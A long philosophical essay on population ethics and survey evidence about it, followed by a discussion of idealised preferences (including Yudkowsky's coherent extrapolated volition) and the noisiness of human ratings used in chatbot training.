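Suppose we could measure happiness on a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss, with 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad overall.

On the total view, a population is better the greater its total welfare. A thousand people with a welfare of 60 each have a total of 60,000. Two thousand people with a welfare of 40 each have a total of 80,000, so theirs is the better population.

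On the average view, a population is better the higher its average welfare. A thousand people at welfare level 60 would therefore be a better population than two thousand at level 40.

Many philosophers also find it intuitive that creating happy people is neutral. In Jan Narveson's slogan, we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On this view, adding one person to the world makes it neither better nor worse, whether that person's level of happiness is 60 or 90.

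The asymmetry is the view that adding a happy person (at +60, for example) is neutral, but adding a person who will suffer (at −60) makes the world worse.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Population ethical intuitions*, used nine online experiments to test how far Americans share these views. The paper reports 5,776 participants in total, but the figures for the separate experiments add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 remained after exclusions.

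In the first experiment, 474 people answered one of two questions. Some imagined a world of 1,000 people, each of whom constantly felt either something like falling in love or something like torture. On average, they said 76 per cent would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed. Others imagined that everyone had both feelings at different times, and said people would need to be happy 75 per cent of the time.

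Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so in the second experiment another 356 people saw the scale from −100 to +100 and considered mild or extreme forms of each feeling. If mild means 1 and extreme means 100, 99 per cent of people would need to be mildly happy to outweigh the extreme suffering of the rest, while only 1 per cent would need to be extremely happy to outweigh everyone else's mild unhappiness. Participants' average answers were 82 and 62 per cent. Their answers changed with intensity in the right direction but far less than this arithmetic requires, perhaps because many of them wanted most people to be happy whatever the intensities.

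In the third experiment, 278 people read that the happiness and unhappiness were mild and exactly equally intense, so that an hour of one would cancel out an hour of the other. The average answer fell to 62 per cent, and the most common answer was 51. More than a third answered 50 or 51 per cent, which means they gave happiness and suffering equal weight.

The Unjournal commissioned two public reviews of the paper. In one, *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers (2025) thinks the wording may explain why the average stayed above 50. Participants said what it would take for the world to be "overall positive", and some may have reserved that phrase for worlds that are clearly good. If the researchers had asked what it would take for the world to be overall negative, people might have said that 62 per cent would have to be unhappy, which would mean they treat happiness and suffering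 alike.

### Adding one person

The next two experiments support this suggestion. In one, 157 people imagined a world of a million people, all at happiness level 0, and rated whether adding one person would make it better or worse, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 for no change. The average rating was 5.06 for a new person at +100 and 3.08 for one at −100. These are about equally far from 4, so participants on average rejected both neutrality and the asymmetry. They rated adding even a person at 0 as a slight improvement, with an average of 4.23.

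In the other experiment, 369 people considered adding someone to an empty world or to one with 10 billion people at a happiness level of 0. On the total view, adding a person at +100 is equally good in either world. On the average view, the new person makes the average 100 in the empty world but raises it by only a hundred-millionth of a point in the populated one. Participants' ratings fell between these views, at 5.64 for the empty world and 4.74 for the populated one. Fewer than 2 per cent said the question made no sense or they didn't know the answer.

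In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, the economist Spears (2019) asked participants about a couple with two children who were considering a third. Participants judged whether various facts should count morally for or against having the child, including that the child would have an especially happy life, would have an especially unhappy life, or would be good at sports. In two versions of the study, with 232 and 186 people, about 74 per cent said that both a happy life and an unhappy life mattered. Only 12.5 and 15.1 per cent gave the answers that fit the asymmetry, counting the unhappy life against having the child but the happy life as irrelevant.

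Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that these answers do not show that people reject the asymmetry. A happy child might bring joy to its parents and siblings. The news could also relieve the couple of a fear that the child would be ill, which is different from giving them a reason to have the child. Some participants may also have had religious reasons to favour more children. Spears tested the first explanation by telling some people that everyone else would be equally well off either way, and this made no difference to their answers, but the test would not rule out the other two explanations.

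Aaron also points to a later experiment by Spears, in which each person considered one child, whose quality of life was set at a level from 0 to 10. Even for a life at 10, no more than about 47 per cent said it counted in favour of having the child. Spears estimates that about three quarters said a life at 0 counted against. Nobody judged both lives, so we can't tell how many individuals held the asymmetry, but the group seems to have given more weight to a bad life than to a good one.

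In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) accepts that the true proportion of people who hold the asymmetry is uncertain. But he argues that if isolating it takes so much philosophical care, people may not have the intuition before they encounter the theory. This is a fair challenge to philosophers who defend the asymmetry mainly because it is intuitive. The evidence suggests that the strict version is a minority view, though many people may hold a weaker version, on which a happy life counts for something but a miserable life counts for more.

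### Larger numbers and higher averages

In the sixth experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 789 people compared civilisations lasting for millions of years, with several planets and no shortage of resources. In each comparison, one civilisation was ten times as large as the other, but everyone in both was equally happy or equally unhappy. Participants later made the same comparisons for people whose lives were exactly neutral. The table shows their average ratings, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger one).

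| Quality of life | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Someone who cared only about average happiness would choose 4 every time, while someone who cared only about total happiness would always want more happy people. Participants wanted more happy people up to a point, but they slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Their enthusiasm for neutral civilisations fell in much the same way, so the reversal seems to come partly from a dislike of enormous civilisations, happy or not. Some participants mentioned crowding in their comments, although they had accepted that overpopulation would not be a problem.

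Participants were also more consistent about preferring fewer unhappy people than about preferring more happy ones. *Making people happy or making happy people?*, by Caviola and colleagues, describes a similar imbalance in an earlier study, Spears (2017). In Spears's study, 46 per cent thought a larger population was better when everyone had an excellent life, and 69 per cent thought a smaller one was better when everyone had a bad life. But when Caviola and colleagues asked for the ideal size of an unhappy civilisation, the median answer was 100 people, not zero. The researchers suggest that some participants may have wanted humanity to continue for its own sake.

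The seventh experiment kept total happiness equal and varied the average. In one case, participants compared 4,000 people at a happiness level of 60 with 6,000 people at 40, both totalling 240,000. They strongly preferred the smaller, happier civilisation, with an average rating of 2.28 on a scale where 1 was the strongest preference for it. When everyone was unhappy, they preferred more people each suffering less to fewer people each suffering more.

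In the eighth experiment, 461 people chose between a civilisation of 1,000 people at happiness level 100 and a much larger but less happy one. Half read instructions to answer quickly and follow their first gut reaction. The others read instructions to "try to think long and hard about the answer" and rely only on their considered reflection, whether or not it agreed with their gut reaction. The table shows the results for happy civilisations, where ratings above 4 favour the larger total happiness and ratings below 4 favour the higher average.

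| Larger civilisation | Its total, compared with 1,000 people at 100 | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

People who reflected gave more weight to totals in every case, but they still preferred 1,000 people at happiness level 100 to a billion at level 50. The instruction to reflect or hurry explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in answers. No group went without an instruction, so we cannot tell whether reflection moved people towards totals or hurrying moved them towards averages. Caviola and colleagues suggest that averages were easier to compare, because participants could read them off the page but had to multiply to find the totals. If so, reflection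 might not favour totals when totals are easier to see.

In one case in the ninth experiment, 482 people compared two civilisations, which were both happy or both unhappy depending on the participant's group. In the unhappy version, one civilisation had 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100. The other had 1,000 people at −100 and another 1,000 at −90, which is close to the worst suffering imaginable. The second civilisation's average is better (−95 instead of −100), but its total is much worse (−190,000 instead of −100,000). Participants nevertheless tended to prefer it, and did so more strongly when the extra people were at −50 or −10. Those who reflected were not significantly less likely to make this choice.

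When the researchers asked the same participants directly, they tended to say that adding unhappy people was bad, even if the new people would be less unhappy than average. Some participants' own judgments conflicted. In the unhappy version, 35 per cent gave this answer but on the whole favoured the civilisations with more unhappy people. In the happy version, 27 per cent said that adding happy people was good but favoured the civilisations without them.

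Some of these participants may have been answering a different question, namely which of the two unhappy civilisations they would rather be born into. If you didn't know who you would be, you should choose the second, because you would have an even chance of being at −90 instead of −100. Caviola and colleagues similarly suggest that people judge a population's happiness as if it all belonged to a single life. Either approach would make the number of sufferers irrelevant.

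### Doubts about the measurements

Reinstein, who summarised the two reviews for The Unjournal, quotes deeper objections from the second, anonymous reviewer. In the experiment with equal totals, only 47 per cent of participants recognised that the totals were equal. When they had to calculate the total, only about a third got it right for the happy civilisation and about a quarter for the unhappy one. Many gave the happiness of a single person as the total for thousands. The reviewer wonders whether such answers express moral intuitions or are close to random.

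Miscalculation doesn't explain the preference for the higher average, however. Random answers would not produce such a strong preference, and the results were similar among people who answered all the questions about averages and totals correctly.

The reviewer's objection to adding up happiness is harder to answer. To say that 4,000 people at 60 have the same total as 6,000 at 40, we have to assume that happiness has units we can sum across people. A participant might understand the multiplication and still think that a total of 240,000 describes nothing real. In the ninth experiment, the researchers excluded people who rejected the assumption that no life below zero is worth living. This kept the answers comparable, but it removed some of the people who disagreed with the framework. Caviola and colleagues note that people may value a life like Van Gogh's for its achievements even if it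 contained more suffering than happiness.

The reviewer also objects to using averages to say what "people believe". In the ninth experiment, when the extra people were at +90 or −90, 17 per cent of participants chose the most extreme answer in favour of the better average and 16 per cent chose the one most in favour of the better total. An average near the middle could therefore hide two opposed groups, as the average reach of Americans' moral concern did. But most participants chose neither extreme, so the researchers have some grounds for saying that many people combine the two principles.

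### Parfit's mere addition argument

More careful participants would still face a problem that Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a world contains 1,000 people at 80. Now compare three populations:

| Population | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at 80 | 80,000 | 80 |
| A+ | 1,000 at 80 and 1,000 at 40 | 120,000 | 60 |
| B | 2,000 at 64 | 128,000 | 64 |

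The two groups in A+ live on separate continents and never meet. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A+ is not worse than A. The original people are just as happy, and the extra people have lives well worth living.
2. B is better than A+. It has the same number of people, a higher total, a higher average and no inequality.
3. So B is not worse than A.

Many people could accept that B is not worse than A, but the argument can be repeated. The next round adds 2,000 people at 32 to B, then compares the result with 4,000 people at 51.2. Each round doubles the population and lowers the level of happiness by a fifth. After ten rounds, there are about a million people at 8.6. After 20 rounds, there are about a billion people at 0.9, whose lives are barely worth living. The argument seems to show that this outcome is no worse than the original thousand people at 80.

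Parfit gave the name "repugnant conclusion" to the still stronger claim that for any population of very happy people, however large, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. The total view implies this because enough tiny benefits can add up to more than any total.

The argument has a gap, because "not worse than" might mean that two populations can't be compared. If A+ is neither better nor worse than A, nor equally good, then B could be better than A+ without being at least as good as A. We can close the gap by making the original people slightly happier in A+, say at 81. Then A+ is better for everyone in A and also adds people with good lives, so it is hard to deny that A+ is better than A.

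The average view blocks the first step, because A+ has a lower average. But suppose we must add either one person at −10 or 1,000 people at +10 to a population of 1,000 people at 100. Adding the suffering person would lower the average only to 99.9, while adding the happy people would lower it to 55. The average view therefore implies that we should add the person who suffers. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion, and it is a serious objection to the average view.

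Neutrality also has a problem. Spears cites an argument by the philosopher John Broome, which we can illustrate with a child called Maya. If a world without Maya is exactly as good as one where she lives at a wellbeing level of 50, and also exactly as good as one where she lives at 60, then the two worlds with Maya must be equally good, even though the second is better for her and worse for nobody. Someone who believes in neutrality can avoid this contradiction by saying that creating Maya makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good, but this leaves the ranking of worlds incomplete.

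### Arrhenius's theorem

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that better theories can't avoid every cost of this kind. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000), he considers rankings of populations that depend only on how well off people are. No such ranking satisfies all six of these conditions:

1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
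2. If it is bad to add some people who are all worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people who are even worse off.
3. For some number of people, adding that many very happy people and one slightly unhappy person is at least as good as adding the same number of people in all with lives barely worth living.
4. The ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion.
5. The ranking avoids the sadistic conclusion, so it is never better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones.
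6. A population in which everyone is equally well off is never worse than an unequal population of the same size with a lower average.

The conflict begins much as in Parfit's argument. If adding people with lives barely worth living never made a happy population worse, we could add a great many, share the happiness equally and arrive at the repugnant conclusion. To avoid that conclusion without favouring inequality, we have to say that adding enough people with lives worth living can be bad. But then adding one person who suffers slightly may be less bad than adding all of them, which is close to the sadistic conclusion. Arrhenius's other conditions make this reasoning exact.

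One response is to give up the fourth condition. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021), by Zuber and 28 co-authors including Spears, Greaves and Gustafsson, argues that a theory is not inadequate just because it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. Agreeing with these claims does not require believing that the repugnant conclusion is true.

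People's reaction to the repugnant conclusion may be unreliable, because nobody can picture a billion lives and "barely worth living" may bring to mind lives that are miserable. Spears notes that some philosophers think comfortable people in rich countries today have lives only barely worth living. If they are right, the huge population in the repugnant conclusion would live about as well as those people do.

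But these reasons don't explain everything in the experiments. Participants preferred 1,000 people at happiness level 100 to 100,000 people at level 50, even though people at level 50 are far from miserable and 100,000 is only the population of a small city. Part of the resistance seems to come from a belief that larger numbers cannot always make up for a lower quality of life. Accepting the repugnant conclusion would mean giving up that belief, but Zuber and colleagues ask only that philosophers stop requiring every theory to avoid the conclusion.

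### Confusion and unresolved conflict

Some of the public's inconsistency is clearly due to confusion. A participant who gives 60 as the total happiness of 4,000 people has misunderstood the question. Someone who says it is bad to add suffering people but chooses the civilisation with more of them has probably not noticed what she is choosing, and might well change one of her answers if a researcher pointed this out.

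People can care about both total and average happiness without being confused. Some philosophers have proposed theories on which extra happy people add less value as a population grows, so that totals matter most in small populations and averages matter most in large ones. This fits the finding that people care more about adding someone to an empty world than to a full one. Such theories must still violate one of Arrhenius's conditions, but so must every other ranking of this kind.

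Across different experiments, participants also made most of the judgments that create Parfit's puzzle. Asked in general terms, participants in the ninth experiment thought it good to add happy people who would be less happy than average, which supports the first step. The preference for higher averages in the seventh experiment supports the second. Yet participants in the eighth tended to resist trading a small, very happy population for a huge one that was only half as happy. Participants differ from philosophers mainly in not having seen these judgments side by side. Bruers proposes showing people the sadistic and repugnant conclusions to see whether their choices change. If people quickly settled on one principle, they were probably just confused at first, but if they understood every step and still found each principle compelling, they would be in much the same position as the philosophers.

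The unresolved conflict is about how to compare populations of different sizes, and it need not extend to whether there should be any people at all. The average view and the total view both imply that a happy population is better than an empty world, if an empty world is assigned a value of zero. Participants judged similarly, rating the addition of one extremely happy person to an empty world at 5.64 out of 7. This rating counts against the idea that ordinary people see no value in the lives that Bostrom's model leaves out, though it does not show how much they would give up for those lives.

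## What it means to prefer something on reflection

Someone can follow every step of Parfit's argument and still not know which population she prefers. Suppose Nadia is comparing two futures for humanity. In Small, a billion people are alive at any time, all at happiness level 80. In Large, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, spread across many planets, all at level 50. Both futures last equally long. Large contains more than 60 times as much happiness, but Nadia leans towards Small, partly because "level 50" makes her picture a grey tower block. She isn't sure, and would like to know what she would prefer on reflection.

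To answer her, we need an idealisation procedure, which is a specified change in information, reasoning or experience that turns actual preferences into preferences on reflection. Philosophers designed most of the well-known procedures to define what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, but we can use them without accepting those definitions. Nadia's preference about humanity may have little to do with her own good, since she will probably die long before either future arrives.

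### Four procedures

The oldest procedure is to give the person full information. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who equated the desirable with what someone would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. In 1979, Richard Brandt gave a more practical version, in which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He included only facts available from the science and public evidence of the person's own time, and he ruled out persuasion by praise, threats or loaded language.

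Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

David Lewis held that to value something is to desire to desire it. A smoker who wishes he did not want cigarettes desires them but doesn't value them. For Lewis, something is a value if people would be disposed to value it once they had imagined it as fully as possible.

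In the method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a person starts with the moral judgments she makes when calm and adequately informed, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, continuing until they all fit together.

| Procedure | What it changes | What it holds fixed | What counts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
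| Full information (Sidgwick, Brandt) | What the person knows about the options, and how vividly | How she tends to respond to facts | What she wants |
| Advice of an improved self (Railton) | Her knowledge, and any errors in her reasoning | The circumstances and limits of the actual self | What the improved self wants the actual self to want |
| Desiring to desire (Lewis) | How fully she imagines the options | The rest of her character | What she wants to want |
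| Reflective equilibrium (Rawls) | Any of her judgments and principles | Nothing permanently | The judgments and principles that fit together |

With full information, Nadia learns what life at level 50 is like. There is no tower block, and the people have friends, work they mostly enjoy and an occasional bad winter, much as she does. She now prefers Large.

The informed Nadia also knows that the actual Nadia sits on a panel that will decide whether to found the first settlement on another planet, and that the panel can't tell a good plan from one that would make the settlers miserable. Humanity can still grow later if it stays small for now, whereas a miserable settlement would be hard to undo. The informed Nadia therefore wants the actual Nadia to favour Small for now, even though she herself prefers Large.

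Lewis's procedure could give a different answer. While imagining Large, Nadia notices that some of its appeal comes from her love of sheer size, which also makes her admire empires. She wishes she didn't have this love, and would rather be someone who wanted Small.

To reach reflective equilibrium, she writes down a principle, the total view, and a judgment, that Small is better than Large. She can't keep both. She can give up the judgment and prefer Large, or keep it and prefer Small by adopting a principle on which extra people add less value as the population grows. Either set of beliefs could be stable, and Rawls's method doesn't determine which she should choose.

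Nadia has made no obvious mistake. She gets different answers because she is answering a different question with each procedure, so she can't find out what she prefers on reflection until she has decided which question she means.

### A version for all humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity as a whole would want and act on that. He did not trust any programmer, himself included, to write down the right moral principles at the first attempt. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for B.

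Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had also "grown up farther together". Each phrase describes a different change:

- Knowing more corrects factual mistakes, such as Fred's belief about the diamond.
- Thinking faster lets people see what they would have seen with another week to consider the problem. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to cover thinking more intelligently.
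- Being more the people we wished we were removes desires that people would disown. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and would later be horrified, then killing Steve is no part of Fred's volition.
- Growing up farther together allows people to influence one another, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

Under the rest of the definition, the AI should rely on results that converge and on wishes that support one another. People's own wishes determine which of their desires the AI should count, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself. Knowing more resembles Sidgwick's procedure, and being more the people we wished we were resembles Lewis's, so Yudkowsky's definition combines changes that led Nadia in different directions.

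Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. *Spread* means that the result is unpredictable. Nadia's volition would have spread if the order in which she read certain books would determine whether she preferred Large or Small. *Muddle* means self-contradiction. Her volition would be muddled if she would regret the missing billions in Small and the lost happiness in Large. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before the result seemed obvious. At a long distance, she couldn't make sense of it.

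These measures affect how much a wish counts. A weak, muddled preference shared by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to make people eat cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all of it.

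Under these rules, disagreement about how large humanity should be need not stop the AI from acting to prevent extinction. Doing so would leave both Small and Large possible, so it should require less agreement than steering humanity towards either.

Yudkowsky had doubts about the rules before he finished the essay. He worried that a compromise programmers built into the AI at the start might be hard to remove later. He wanted the procedure mainly as a way to ask humanity what it wants, and humanity might choose to replace it. He also warned people against using the idea on their friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should not claim to know his volition better than he does.

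Stuart Armstrong, in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, sees a tension in the proposal, because the further the AI extrapolates people's wishes, the harder it becomes to find agreement among them. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and a libertarian may behave much alike towards their neighbours. They differ more in how they vote, and most in how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. Armstrong therefore suggests combining people's present wishes first and extrapolating afterwards.

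The order can change the result even when the extrapolation corrects only one false belief. Suppose nine people vote on Nadia's question. Five favour Small and four favour Large, but two of the five favour Small only because they wrongly think a large population would starve. If the AI corrects each person first, these two switch sides and Large wins by six to three. If it combines their votes and beliefs first, the group favours Small by five to four and believes by seven to two that a large population would have enough food. The group's majority belief is already correct, so the AI changes nothing and Small wins.

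Combining first can thus preserve a mistake along with present agreement. Commenters on Armstrong's post also questioned how deep the agreement is, since social pressure can make people behave alike even when their values differ. Another reply was that the AI should predict what people would choose while living through particular situations, which would give their ideologies less influence. Nadia might choose differently if she had to tell a particular family that their town could not grow.

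### Why an improved self should count

Subjectivists hold that things are good for a person because of her own desires or other attitudes. Some of them idealise, meaning that they count the attitudes an improved version of her would have instead of her actual ones. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch questioned this by comparing it to replacing a watch's battery. Replacing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch that runs properly will show it more accurately. But if a person's attitudes determine what is good for her, there is no independent fact that an improved version of her could track more accurately. Enoch thought subjectivists idealise mainly to avoid implausible results, such as that a man who mistakes petrol for gin would benefit from drinking it. He considered this ad hoc without a better reason, though he allowed that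 philosophers who openly want to revise our ordinary idea of value have a better defence.

Sobel replies that what each option would be like is an independent fact to get right. When Nadia rejects Large because she pictures a tower block, she is wrong about what Large would be like. Sobel compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the person cleanse their palate between flavours and vary the order, without knowing which flavour will win. They have good reason to improve the test even though the person's own liking determines the right answer.

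He also rejects the suggestion that only a person's actual desires can connect her to her good. For example, a visitor who asks local people where to eat doesn't see the preferences she might form after hearing their answer as alien to her.

Sobel's argument gives a good reason to correct Nadia's picture of Large, but it gives less support for changing her in other ways. She may still love size when her picture of Large is perfectly accurate, so removing that love requires a different justification. The philosopher Dale Dorsey likewise argues that critics and defenders of idealisation have both missed that it can play very different roles. Sobel's defence did not persuade Enoch, who titled his reply *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

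### Whether one mind can compare very different lives

Sobel argued in 1994 that a perfect forecast might be impossible. Suppose someone wants to compare all the first kisses she might have. Once she has experienced several, she can no longer learn what another would be like for someone who had never been kissed.

In 1995, Connie Rosati raised a broader doubt about whether one person can compare different lives from the inside. What a life is like depends partly on the character of the person living it. A monk in Small may love silence, while a trader in a crowded city in Large may find it unbearable. If Nadia keeps her own character, she may not fully understand either life from the inside. If she takes on the monk's character and then the trader's, it isn't clear whose character she should have when she compares the two lives.

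Sobel considered letting the person live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and remember them all at the end. But someone who suddenly remembered a thousand lives might be overwhelmed, and her judgment might be unsound or no longer her own.

One reply is to require less knowledge. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and that Lewis required accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Nadia could meet Williams's condition without having lived in Large. She is also choosing a future for humanity, not a life for herself, so she might rely on what the monk and the trader say about their own lives. Despite his earlier objection, Sobel considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of wellbeing available.

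David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same fact can affect people's desires differently depending on whether they meet it in words, pictures or some other form. This objection applies even when the facts are few and simple. Two accurate presentations, both vivid, could move Nadia in opposite directions. A film about one happy child who would exist only in Large might win her over to it, while a chart showing average happiness falling from 80 to 50 might turn her against it.

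Brandt could answer that the person should see both the film and the chart, each more than once. But her preference may still depend on how often she sees each and which she sees last. In the study of birds and oil ponds, a chart might have drawn people's attention to the number of birds, but that alone wouldn't make the chart the right way to present the facts.

### Whether a consistent chooser lies underneath

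Nadia might have a consistent preference that the film and the chart obscure. Many economists who study inconsistent choices assume something similar. They treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that these economists implicitly picture a rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and give no psychological account of how that chooser would think.

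In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were given the mug and then named a selling price valued it at $7.12. The difference seems irrational, since both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money. But this doesn't tell us whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for the following week, and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Again, it isn't obvious whether choosing the healthy snack or the unhealthy one was the mistake.

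Infante and colleagues accept that some choices have a clear correct answer. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the price list is confusing, it is reasonable to say she really wanted the cheaper one. Economists can judge her choice by price, which doesn't depend on how she sees the choice, but they have no similar standard for the mug.

Thoma (2020) discusses a book in which Sugden develops this argument, and calls it a powerful critique. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the argument's targets, questioned it. In their reply, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

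*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a form of preference purification that does not assume an inner chooser. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist who relies on structural rationality can look for a coherent set of preferences without assuming that an inner chooser already holds them.

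This avoids the doubtful psychology, but coherence alone still doesn't determine the mug's value. A student would be consistent if she valued it at $3.12, $5 or $7.12, as long as she gave the same value both times. Similarly, if Nadia chooses Small after seeing the chart and Large after seeing the film, she could become consistent by choosing either future both times.

### Who chooses the procedure

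Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose program contains the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent and check that its goal had not changed. Carlsmith assumes that people have no single place where their goals are written down, only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits. An idealisation procedure for a person therefore partly determines what her values are, so it matters a great deal who or what chooses it.

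Requiring that Nadia know every fact about the world wouldn't settle which kind of reflection should count. Carlsmith points out that a mind with full information would be nothing like a human being. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny machines and insists that happy puppies would be a terrible mistake by comparison. The actual Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone wrong. Complete information also wouldn't settle how to weigh one value against another. Nadia could know every fact about Small and Large and still have to decide how much happiness matters compared with numbers.

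Nadia might use her present attitudes to choose the procedure instead, but they may conflict too. She loves size and wishes she didn't. Both attitudes are desires, and it isn't obvious why the wish to be rid of a desire should override that desire. She might also be wrong to trust a procedure. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no errors of fact or logic, would turn him into an egoist. Given his present attitudes, he might favor reading everything, but he may take the prediction as a reason to skip this novel.

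The remaining possibility is to let the improved self choose the procedure for reflection, but this is circular, because we need a procedure to find out who the improved self is. It also isn't enough that a person who has gone through a procedure approves of it. Someone could brainwash Nadia into wanting only paperclips and into believing that the brainwashing had improved her judgment.

Carlsmith considers two replies. One is that different procedures might converge on the same values, though he doesn't assume they will. The other is that we might tolerate some disagreement between them, since many useful concepts have vague boundaries. He thinks none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would spend his resources on eating bricks, so he can still call that a mistake. Nadia could likewise call choosing extinction a mistake if every procedure led her to rank it below both Small and Large.

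Carlsmith also worries that idealisation can make people too passive. Imagine that Nadia already has full information and believes she should do whatever she would do with full information. When she asks what that is, she is waiting for her own decision. At some point she has to choose, with no existing answer to discover. Carlsmith therefore prefers to treat imagined versions of himself as advisers. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith thought the friend could reject that self's authority.

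If several informed and coherent versions of Nadia disagree, they could vote. Seven might choose Large and three Small. But some of the seven might want Large for its total happiness and others for the glory of a great civilisation. The actual Nadia might share neither aim and not feel inclined to accept the result.

She could instead choose one of these versions of herself as a kind of trustee to judge on her behalf, much as people choose a representative. She would look at each version's whole outlook, decide which one she would most like to become, and accept that version's ranking. People already do something like this when they pick a role model, or turn down a job because of the kind of person it would make them.

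Nadia can make the final choice even though she is the same confused person whom the procedure was supposed to improve. The candidates are all well informed and consistent already, so choosing among them does not bring back the errors that the procedure removed. This argument is more convincing for a choice of career than for the future of humanity, because Nadia's wish to become a certain kind of person gives others little reason to accept Small or Large. It also works only if she would choose the same trustee whenever she considered the candidates. If she would pick one after a good night's sleep and another after a bad one, there is still no single future that she prefers on reflection.

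## Whether preferences on reflection can be known

Even if Nadia settled on a procedure for reflecting, she would still have to find out where it leads. Barnett doubted that anyone could know this about the public. A sceptic could defend his doubt as follows:

1. Hardly anyone has reflected at length on humanity's future, so nobody can observe what people would conclude.
2. What they would conclude depends on the path their reflection happened to take.
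3. People's behaviour, including what they say, does not determine what they value, so nobody can work out their conclusions from it.
4. The futures in question are unlike anything people have experienced, so their preferences about familiar things are no guide either.
5. So nobody can know what people would prefer for humanity on reflection.

Step 1 is true but doesn't establish the sceptic's conclusion by itself. The woman choosing between two flats hasn't yet heard about the trains under the cheaper one, but her sister, who has seen how she reacts to noise, may know that she will want the other flat once she hears about them. We often predict what people will think after learning something, so the sceptic needs the other steps to show that we can't do so here.

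### Preferences made while answering

The order in which philosophers read moral cases affects their judgments, which is some evidence for step 2. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave a deeper reason to expect such effects, arguing that people often have constructed preferences, which they form while answering a question.

His main evidence came from the gambling experiments in which people chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Suppose one bet offers a 90 per cent chance of $10 and another a 10 per cent chance of $90, so that both are worth $9 on average. When asked to choose, a person may think mostly about her chance of winning and take the first. When asked to price each bet, she is already thinking in dollars, so the $90 may lead her to price the second higher. If she had ranked the bets before anyone asked, her choice and her prices should have given the same ranking.

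The same problem may affect the training of AI. Developers ask people to rate a chatbot's responses, then train it to produce responses that people would rate highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many such ratings don't express genuine preferences. In one collection of ratings, someone scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Someone else scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another. In a second collection, one person gave the maximum score for harm to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and a zero to a differently worded request for much the same help.

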